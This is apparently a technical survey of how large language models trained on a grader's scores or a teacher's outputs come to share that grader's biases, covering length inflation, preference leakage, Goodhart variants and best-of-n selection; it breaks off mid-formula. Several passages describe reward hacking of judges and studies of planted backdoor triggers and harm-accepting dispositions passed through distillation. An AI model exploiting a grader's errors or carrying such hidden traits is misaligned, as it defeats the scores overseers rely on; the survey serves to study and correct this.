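# Inheriting a grader's bias versus exploiting it: how trained language models come to please the model that scores them

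## Graders, trained policies and two ways a bias passes between them

Developers often train one large language model on the scores of another. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, needs some signal of which answers are good, and for open-ended questions a calculator or compiler can't provide one. So a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model has systematic preferences, for instance for long answers, heavy formatting or self-praise, and the trained model often shows them too. A preference can pass from the scoring model to the trained model in two ways, and the trained model may look much the same in either case.

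Length is the most familiar example. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer medical questions, and changed only the judge, the model that scored the answers, between runs. They tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Before training, its answers averaged 1,610 characters, and 4.2 per cent of them hit a cap of roughly 4,000 characters. After training, 97 per cent hit the cap when the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and 16.3 per cent did when it was Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite. All the judges used the same written criteria, so the criteria alone cannot explain the difference.

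The judge may give somewhat higher scores to longer answers, so that training reinforced the few long answers the untrained model already wrote. Or training may have pushed the model into a kind of answer it had hardly ever written before, which the judge scores far above its worth. The two cases call for different repairs. If the model picked up an ordinary preference, the developer should change the data or the grader. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which changed the grader, reports that a model trained on preference labels from criteria that favor clarity and conciseness gained 2.8 points when the chat benchmark Arena-Hard corrected for style, while a model trained on labels from a standard reward model lost 4.8. If training instead exploited the grader's errors on unusual answers, a better grader still helps, but the developer may never foresee all the odd outputs it would have to handle, so limiting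 the optimization becomes the more natural remedy.

Liu and colleagues tried one repair of each kind on the run with gpt-4o-mini as judge, where answers had grown to an average of 3,869 characters (their running text gives 2,930). A length penalty, which changes the reward, reduced the average to 1,815. Low-rank adaptation, which restrains the optimization by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, reduced it to 1,629. Neither lowered the benchmark score. Because both repairs worked, we can't tell from this case which explanation is true.

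### Policies, graders and three ways of training

A *policy* is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *base policy* is the same model before the training stage in question, and the *base rate* of a kind of output is the probability that the base policy produces it. In the medical example, the base rate of answers at the cap was 4.2 per cent.

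A *grader* is whatever scores responses for training. It may be a reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers, or a general language model instructed to judge. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reward model's score a proxy because at best it correlates with how well the chatbot performs. Here, the *proxy score* is the training grader's score, and the *gold score* comes from a stronger reference that stands in for true quality.

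A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor within a day". In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of yeses. Liu and colleagues have the judge read the whole rubric and return a single rating, which probably leaves more room for preferences outside the rubric.

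*Offline distillation* trains a student model on a fixed set of outputs that a teacher model wrote. The student learns to give each successive word of the teacher's text a higher probability. This training uses no scores. If the teacher writes long outputs, the student will too.

*Best-of-n* draws n responses to a prompt from the policy, has the grader score them and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The developer can show that response to a user or add it to a training set.

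*Reinforcement learning* updates the policy itself, again and again, on the scores of its own responses. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, set out compactly. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, eight in the medical example, and each response i gets an *advantage*:

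$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here R is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can change the policy. The updated policy then generates the next group, so the candidates change with every update. This is an important difference from best-of-n, which always samples from the same policy.

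Suppose seven answers score 0.70 and one slightly longer answer scores 0.72. Dividing by σ gives the longer answer an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 0.95. So when the answers in a group would otherwise score the same, a slight bias in the grader can affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

To say how far training has moved a policy π from its base policy π₀, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

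$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is averaged over the trained policy's outputs, so outputs that the base policy gave almost no probability add a lot to it once they become common. Raising the share of answers at the cap from 4.2 to 97 per cent requires a divergence of at least 2.9 nats, while raising a kind of answer with a base rate of one in a billion to that share requires about 20. Many training objectives subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

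Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers for reasons that have little to do with the grader's preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an NVIDIA model, says that responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the model's reasoning, although the grader received only the final answer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the algorithm, which applies the same advantage to every word of a response. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), reasoning and final answers both grew longer, and length penalties in the part of training that used a reward model helped contain the growth. A long answer is therefore only a hint that a bias has passed from the grader to the policy.

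### The score in three parts

It helps to write the grader's score s for a response y to a prompt x as a sum:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(y) + e(x,y)$$

The first term, q, is the true quality of the response. In the second term, f(y) measures a trait that ordinary responses show to varying degrees, such as length, and b is the extra score the grader consistently gives for it. The last term, e, is an error that is near zero on ordinary responses but large on a few rare ones.

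This model is meant for explanation, and nobody has measured its three terms separately for a real grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a related decomposition in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* for CHERRL, a training environment in which they deliberately add a known bias to a judge. They write the judge's score as true reward plus a bias term plus evaluation noise. Their bias term includes all the judge's biases, whether or not the policy often produces the outputs that trigger them. The three-part sum splits that term by base rate and leaves out the noise.

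Even with the formula, quality and trait are hard to separate. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as its grader scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266, when Liu and colleagues cut its answers at about 1,024 tokens (word pieces). On the full English set, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322 against the untrained model's 0.257. Some of the added text evidently met rubric criteria, but another language model did that grading, and it may well favor longer answers too.

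With the three terms, the main definitions are as follows.

*Inheritance* means that the policy takes on the grader's preference, either by copying the grader's text or through selection among outputs that the base policy already produces. In selection, b·f favors the answer with more of the trait when two answers are equally good. Copying doesn't involve the score, and the policy picks up the trait because the grader's own writing shows it.

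*Amplification* means that training makes a trait far more frequent when the grader mildly favours it and the base policy already shows it. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewards for reasoning steps, explains how this happens to length when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the net push toward longer text in a group is the sum, over its responses, of advantage times length. That sum is positive exactly when the correct responses are longer on average than the incorrect ones. *Cliff* calls GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of the correlation between length and correctness in the policy's own samples, and concludes that there is nothing to exploit if the correctness check is sound. If a judge's score replaces correctness, however, the sum becomes proportional to the covariance between score and length within the group.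 When b is above zero, that covariance is positive even if length and quality are unrelated, and the push recurs at every update as long as the answers still differ in length.

*Exploitation* means that optimization moves the policy to outputs that were previously rare or absent and that the grader overrates. This shift is due to e. The base policy's ordinary answers don't reveal the problem, because e is close to zero on them.

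Amplification makes the boundary between inheriting a bias and exploiting it disputable. If the base rate of 4.2 per cent held for every question, and the judge always picked an answer at the cap when it had one, then keeping the best of 82 samples from the base policy would be enough to produce the 97 per cent of answers at the cap. On that reading, the medical model inherited its length. But length was measured only up to the cap, so we can't tell whether the trained model's answers resemble the longest ones from before training or would have run on for pages.

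Whether an answer counts as "rare" also depends on how it is described. Any particular answer of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so only *kinds* of answer can have a useful base rate, and someone has to choose the kinds. "Longer than 4,000 characters" may describe one base answer in 24, while "longer than 4,000 characters and gives the same advice three times" may describe one in ten thousand. The same trained policy then counts as amplifying under the coarse description and as exploiting under the fine one. No threshold in the definitions settles this, and it's not clear that one should.

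### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The distinction resembles an older one in the literature on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms behind the law, two of which are similar to the two routes.

In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects its noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high score then probably reflects both good quality and favorable noise, so the answer's quality falls short of its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points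 of quality. If the variances are equal, that is half a point. Because average quality still rises with the score, Garrabrant, who first proposed the four types in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, advises continuing to choose the highest-scoring option.

In *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy's relation to quality breaks down at extreme values, because those cases differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be too simple a model, omitting terms that hardly matter in the familiar range but dominate outside it. Or the relation itself may change past some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A grader that learned "longer is better"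 from answers of up to a page is extrapolating when it scores one of twenty pages. For this problem, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it falls outside the domain in which the proxy was learned.

Inheritance by selection loosely resembles regressional Goodhart, and exploitation loosely resembles extremal Goodhart. Copying involves no selection on a score, so no form of Goodhart's law applies to it directly. A steady preference also differs from noise. Noise favours a long answer on one prompt and a short one on the next, so it teaches the policy no lasting habit, whereas the premium b·f pushes in the same direction on every prompt. Gao and colleagues place length under a different category, *causal Goodhart*. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may use length as a feature, and longer answers then win without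 being more informative. They expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments.

Extremal Goodhart can occur even when the base policy could already produce every output. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which proxy and goal follow a correlated normal distribution, except that no point can lie beyond a certain distance from the centre. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, the goal improves too. If we draw enough points, the one we keep lies at the edge, where the shape of the boundary determines its goal value and the correlation no longer matters. This is best-of-n sampling from a fixed distribution with a very large n. Conversely, an output can be new and overrated without having an extreme score, since many ordinary answers may already get a nine on a ten-point scale.

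How the errors are distributed seems to matter more than the label. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, optimizing the proxy does very little harm. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are rare but more common than huge successes, and the proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. The term e in the three-part score is meant to behave in the second way, nearly always negligible but occasionally larger than any real difference in quality.

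The fourth type, *adversarial Goodhart*, requires an agent with goals of its own that works against the measure. A policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes without such goals or any awareness that a grader exists, though words like "exploit" and "hack" can suggest otherwise. When reinforcement learning is described as an active search for those mistakes, "active" means that the optimization process keeps generating new candidates near whatever scored well last time. A GRPO update uses the text of the responses, their probabilities and their rewards, and it would raise the probability of an overrated phrase in the same way if the policy had no representation of a judge. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a comparable form of selection pressure, in which each generation starts from what the last one selected.

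Most current definitions of reward hacking also leave out intent, but they differ in what they count as hacking. Wang and colleagues call it hacking when the bias part of the score rises on average while true reward stalls or falls. That excludes a run in which answers get both better and longer, yet *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that real improvement and exploitation of a judge's errors do coexist as the proxy reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* defines hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, which covers both inheritance by selection and exploitation.

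## Copying a grader's style through its own text

The simplest way for a grader's habits to reach a policy is through offline distillation, which involves no reward. A developer trains a student on a teacher's outputs and later uses the teacher, or a related model, to judge the student. This is common. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found Vicuna, Alpaca and other models derived from GPT-4 or related models on two leaderboards and a benchmark that all use GPT-4 as the judge.

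The teacher first writes an answer y to each prompt x, and the student then minimizes

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where T is the teacher's distribution, π the student's, and y_t the token at position t. Up to a constant, this loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the teacher's answers, and it is lowest when the student gives every answer the teacher's own probability. If the teacher opens six answers in ten with a heading, a perfectly fitted student will too. The judge need not even exist yet.

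Only afterwards does the judge score the student. In the three-part score, let the trait f be the teacher's style, so that b is the judge's premium for it. Training has then changed the student's average premium by

$$b\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\big)$$

The judge determines b, and the training text determines the difference in brackets. If this account is right, a judge should overrate the student even though the student was trained without any reward. The overrating should be larger when the judge is more closely related to the source of the text, because a related judge is more likely to have a positive b for that style. The student should also show the style no more often than the teacher does, since the loss does not reward exceeding the teacher's rate.

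### Why a judge favours text like its own

The copying account has to explain why b is positive, and the usual explanation is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere. One proposed cause is familiarity. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is low when the model would probably have written something similar. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarizes earlier work suggesting that self-preference is one case of a broader preference for low-perplexity text. This would fit the copying account well, because a student of the judge should write text that has low perplexity for the judge.

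But familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity, using a ratio that equals 1 when the judge shows no self-preference. Among the least surprising quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge could recognize its own output, with a ratio of 1.88 on LiveCodeBench.

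A strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that comparing scores alone can confuse quality with self-bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality statistically and still finds positive self-bias in GPT judges and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own outputs lower than their quality warranted. So b is not positive for every model, and where it is zero or negative, copying the judge's text should not raise the student's score.

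### Overrating without a reward

Li and colleagues tested the full sequence. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of each student model on each teacher's answers. The students were Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, in versions without instruction training, because that training might have introduced another model's style. Each teacher then judged its own student against another teacher's student on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, the second of which corrects for much of the effect of answer length.

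Their *preference leakage score* compares how two judges rate the same two students. Write W_ij for the win rate that judge j gives student i, where student i learned from model i. Then

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j = \frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1 per cent of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8 per cent. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 per cent above the average of the two, 45.95 per cent. Gemini gave its own student 63.2 per cent, which is 16.9 per cent above the corresponding average of 54.05 per cent. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4 per cent. When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score nearly equals the change in win rate from swapping the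 judge, which here is 18.3 points.

| Student | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
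| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The overrating appears without any reward, and it is large for some pairs of judges but not all. The score adds up the biases of both judges, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Since every large value in the table involves Gemini, Gemini may account for most of it. Comparisons of the students by three human annotators on 100 of the questions are consistent with this. Measured against the annotators' choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and LLaMA least. But the effect also appears without Gemini. In a later test, GPT-4o paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10.4 per cent with Mistral students and 11.7 with Qwen ones. LLaMA paired with Claude scored −3.5 and 0.9, which is consistent with *Play Favorites*, where a smaller Llama model showed no self-preference.

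A difference between two judges doesn't by itself show that either is wrong, so Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of answers that people had labelled. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related answer was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected that answer. The gap was 18.3 points when GPT-4 was warned against self-preference, and 7.3 after a correction fitted on similar held-out cases. It's not clear what these figures measure. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a GPT-4 student, but the appendix describes pairing GPT-4's own answer with its student's. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points would be ordinary self-preference.

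The evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 Preview itself gained one place. Three related models are a small sample, and the two leaderboards differ in more than the judge.

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on one pair of students, Mistral trained on GPT-4o's answers and Mistral trained on Gemini's. They varied the teacher's share of the training data from 10 to 70 per cent and filled the rest with human-written answers or answers from various other models. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no share below which the effect clearly vanished. Mixing in other data should therefore reduce the overrating but may not eliminate it.

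The training method had a larger effect. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers gave the score of 23.6 per cent. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with the better one labelled, gave 5.2 per cent. When the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without training on them, the score was −2.7. Li and colleagues attribute the low DPO score to a lower risk of memorization under pairwise training. A simpler explanation may be that the student in the DPO run never trained on anything the teacher wrote. It had first learned from human-written text, and the teacher supplied only the labels.

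### Why subjective questions suffer most

The leakage score was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It was also lower when the judge's stated reasons concerned completeness than when they concerned fairness. The three-part score suggests why. Leaving rare errors aside, the judge prefers the related student's answer A to answer B when

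$$b\,[f(A) - f(B)] > q(B) - q(A)$$

If A gets a sum wrong and B gets it right, the right-hand side is large and a modest premium for style can't overcome it. A premium of the same size may decide the comparison between two competent short stories if they are close enough in quality. GPT-4o sorted the questions and reasons into categories, so the finer distinctions among them deserve some caution, but the contrast with mathematics is what one would expect.

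### Kinship between judge and data source

Li and colleagues distinguish three relations between the model that writes the data and the model that judges. They may be the same model. One may have been produced by further training the other's weights or by training on the other's outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, and so share much of their architecture and pretraining data.

In a test of indirect inheritance, the Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral student. The new student never saw any text by the judge, but the score was still 19.3 per cent when both rounds used the same prompts and 22.3 per cent with new prompts. Direct copying had given 23.6 per cent, so little of the effect was lost in the second generation.

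The score was lower when the judge was only from the same family as the student's teacher. It was 8.9 per cent with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro judging students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash, and 2.8 per cent with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro as judges. This is roughly the order expected from copying, but the older judges are also weaker models, and more random judging would shrink the score however closely the models were related. The score is also rather sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt. A new prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for the original pair from 28.7 to 38.7 per cent.

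Studies of existing models mostly find that judges favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines judges that read images as well as text. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 preferences for one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two successors. The first reuses LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the second builds on material derived from the first. *Play Favorites* found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models of their own family but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. These results are one reason to use a panel of judges from several families.

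*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports no detectable family bias in a comparison of scores from DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the two judges was 0.128 on answers by DeepSeek R1 and 0.114 to 0.122 on answers by other models. Extracting causal relationships from a text probably leaves less room for style than open-ended chat does. Judges still seem more likely to overrate answers from their own model family, but they don't always do so.

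### Which features the student copies

A student model could copy its teacher's vocabulary, layout or sentence structure. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's outputs. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from one of five larger models, with all five as candidate teachers.

Text similarity did little to identify a student's teacher. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the word overlap between the student and its true teacher was 0.54, while two other candidates had 0.56. A classifier that used only such similarity scores did barely better than guessing. Perplexity failed too, although a teacher would be expected to assign low perplexity to its student's text. Gemma, for example, assigned much *higher* perplexity to film-review summaries by its own student. If this also holds for stronger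 students, it would somewhat weaken the familiarity explanation of overrating, since the judge would be favouring text to which it doesn't assign especially high probability.

Grammar worked better. A *part-of-speech template* is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, regardless of the actual words. Using the 50 most common templates of length four, Wadhwa and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the teachers' text and applied it to the students'. Its accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 across seven datasets, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Classifiers using n-grams, which are short runs of actual words, reached 0.44 to 0.68 and did slightly better on one dataset, Alpaca's general instructions. (The paper's running text gives somewhat different accuracies from its table, but in the same order.) Word sequences therefore carry part of the footprint too, and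 only the raw overlap scores carry almost none.

This makes sense given the training loss. A sentence pattern can recur in answers on any subject, so much more of the training text reinforces it than reinforces a phrase about photosynthesis. This difference may also explain why Li and colleagues found somewhat higher leakage in smaller students. They suggest that a small model may learn little beyond frequently repeated features, such as format.

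The features that identify a student's teacher may not be the ones the judge rewards. To test this, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For the GPT and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 without the original style, 9.8 without the format and 11.2 without the wording. For the LLaMA and Gemini students, it fell from 18.8 per cent to 14.6, 14.5 and 18.2 respectively. Style and format therefore matter more than wording, but no single removal eliminated the effect, and the rewriting model presumably left some of its own style in the answers.

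The judges apparently don't need to know whose student wrote an answer. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance, with GPT-4o correct 52 per cent of the time when it compared two answers. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students wrote an answer was correct 82.4 per cent of the time, so the text contained identifying information that the judges couldn't report, whether or not they used it.

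### Dispositions in correct answers

The traits discussed so far are at least partly visible in the text. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, asked whether ordinary answers can also carry a teacher's way of making decisions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short workplace scenarios with opposite endings. One version became more willing to accept harm to people for an operational goal, and the other became less willing. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science and technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all the teacher versions could answer correctly, and trained students from other model families on the correct answers.

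They measured *harm avoidance*, the share of scenarios on the benchmark ManagerBench in which a model gives up some operational benefit to spare people a risk. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0 per cent of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 28.1 and 51.5 per cent. The order was the same in repeat runs with two more random seeds. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, and every answer in it was correct.

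Part of the signal comes from what Tang and Yen call *divergence tokens*, positions where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would most likely write different next tokens. About 2 per cent of positions qualify, and the most common are words such as "the", punctuation and formatting marks. Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. Paraphrasing all the answers with a third model didn't remove the gap. Later DPO training for safety raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained below students of the unmodified one.

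*Imprinting* shows that a developer who keeps only correct answers, or has another model reword them, may still pass on a habit that no reader would find in the text. It doesn't show that graders overrate their students, because it didn't involve a judge's preference. The effect was specific, though. Willingness to comply with harmful requests didn't vary consistently by teacher, and one student showed hardly any effect from a second pair of teachers, which Tang and Yen built from Mistral-Small. A smaller gap also appeared when the teachers only scored text the students wrote, a kind of distillation that can itself lead to exploitation.

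### Whether the teacher's habits set a limit

If a student copies its teacher, it should stop at the teacher's level. The two pairs of teachers in *Imprinting* can be used to check this directly. For each pair, the table shows the percentage-point difference in harm avoidance between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, and between their students.

| Teacher model | Between the teachers | Qwen2.5-7B students | Ministral-8B students | Granite-4.1-8B students |
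|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 26.8 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

In all six cases the students differ less than their teachers do, as predicted. The absolute levels follow a less clear pattern. Qwen2.5-7B began at 35.3 per cent harm avoidance, close to the unmodified Mistral teacher's 36.8, but fell to 26.6 after training on that teacher's answers. The loss draws the student toward the teacher only on the kind of text it trains on, here solutions to technical questions, so its behavior on management dilemmas depends on how it generalizes.

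*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of a trait comes from the teacher. The trait is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule planted in training, which makes the teacher give a fixed refusal when a request contains the meaningless string "tq". For some teachers the string was always at the end of the request, and for others it was at a random position. Smaller students then trained on 3,000 prompts, 5 per cent of which contained the string. Some students learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities for each next token, and others learned from the text alone. A third group had no teacher and learned from human-written answers, with the same refusal on prompts containing the string.

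Sumit and colleagues measured *selectivity*, the refusal rate on "tq" minus the average rate on six other two-letter strings. With the string at the end, Qwen students scored 0.013 without a teacher, 0.398 with the teacher's text and 0.513 with its text and probabilities. Text alone produced 77 per cent of the gain from text and probabilities together. For Llama students with randomly placed strings, it produced 49 per cent. Text can carry much of a trait, but adding the probabilities transfers more of it.

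Llama students with the string at the end reached 0.910 with full distillation and 0.886 with no teacher. Without the students that had no teacher, one would have credited the teacher with a trait that the students learned from 150 examples in the data. Li and colleagues partly guard against this mistake by comparing students of different teachers on identical prompts. Adding a student trained on human answers would show how much of a shared trait, such as length, comes from any particular teacher.

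The students' rules were sometimes narrower than the teacher's and sometimes broader. Gemma teachers that had seen the string only at the end also refused in 44 to 89 per cent of cases when it appeared inside the request, while their distilled students did so in 10 to 14 per cent. In another run, the trigger was a whole sentence about the "regulatory climate". The Qwen teachers refused 45 per cent of requests with a different, harmless sentence, and their students refused 56 per cent. No reward caused the students' higher rate, so a student that shows a trait more often than its teacher has not necessarily exploited a grader, especially on prompts unlike those it trained on.

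## Selecting among existing outputs: best-of-n and fixed preference pairs

Unlike copying, best-of-n uses the grader's score, but it can only pick outputs sampled from the base policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta trained Llama 2 on responses selected by best-of-n. Such training is offline distillation with the best-of-n sampler as the teacher, so a student that only fits the sampler's outputs shares its limits.

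### How far selection can move a policy

The grader can only choose among the responses it is given. If an output has base rate p, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. So best-of-n can't make any output, or any kind of output, more than n times as likely as it was, however much the grader overrates it.

Most outputs gain much less than that. Rank the base policy's outputs by score, and let u be the share of them that score below a given output. If no two outputs tie and each is individually rare, best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 16 the top output becomes 16 times as likely, while an output in the middle of the ranking falls to about a two-thousandth of its former probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, which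 gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers long used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. At most, the sampler always returns the better output, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest single output is far below 1. This is usually true of long answers at moderate n, but not of yes-or-no answers.

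Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's outputs have some trait, such as a bulleted list, and the grader always prefers an answer that has it. The policy also produces a strange output, with a base rate of one in a million, that the grader scores above everything else.

| n | Share with the common trait | Share of the rare output | KL, upper bound (nats) | KL if only the trait matters (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
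| 1 | 30% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.0004% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 0.0016% | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 0.0064% | 3.17 | 1.20 |

Selection amplifies the common trait very quickly but barely amplifies the rare error. With 16 samples per prompt, nearly every selected answer has a list, while the strange output still appears in only about one in 60,000. Giving the strange output an even chance of appearing would take about 693,000 samples per prompt.

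The last column assumes that the sampler picks at random among answers with lists. It levels off at 1.20 nats because the share of answers with lists can't rise above 100 per cent. A real grader also has preferences among answers with lists, so the actual divergence stays close to the upper bound. At n = 64, roughly 2 of the 3.17 nats come from these other preferences, which may concern accuracy or be further biases.

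The ceiling applies to a single round of selection. If the developer trains on the winners and samples again from the trained policy, the factors multiply. Three rounds at n = 64 are equivalent to selecting once from 64³ (262,144) samples, although the policy writes only 192 responses per prompt. A student that fitted each round's winners perfectly would produce the one-in-a-million output 0.0064 per cent of the time after the first round, 0.4 per cent after the second, 23 per cent after the third and practically always after the fourth. In practice, the student might never learn to produce it, because the first round over 10,000 prompts yields less than one such winner on average. Still, the safety of selection evidently depends on sampling from a fixed policy.

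### Why too many samples can hurt

Even with a fixed policy, errors that are individually rare may not be rare as a group. Suppose a grader has 10,000 different blind spots, each covering one in a million of the base policy's outputs. Together they cover 1 per cent. If an output in a blind spot always wins, the best of 64 samples is one of them 47 per cent of the time. The chance of selecting such an output depends mainly on n multiplied by the combined base rate of everything the grader overrates. It is small when that product is far below 1 and close to certain when the product is well above 1.

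Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem. They compare the true quality of the best-of-n answer with that of some better policy π*, and prove that the shortfall is at most of the order

$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

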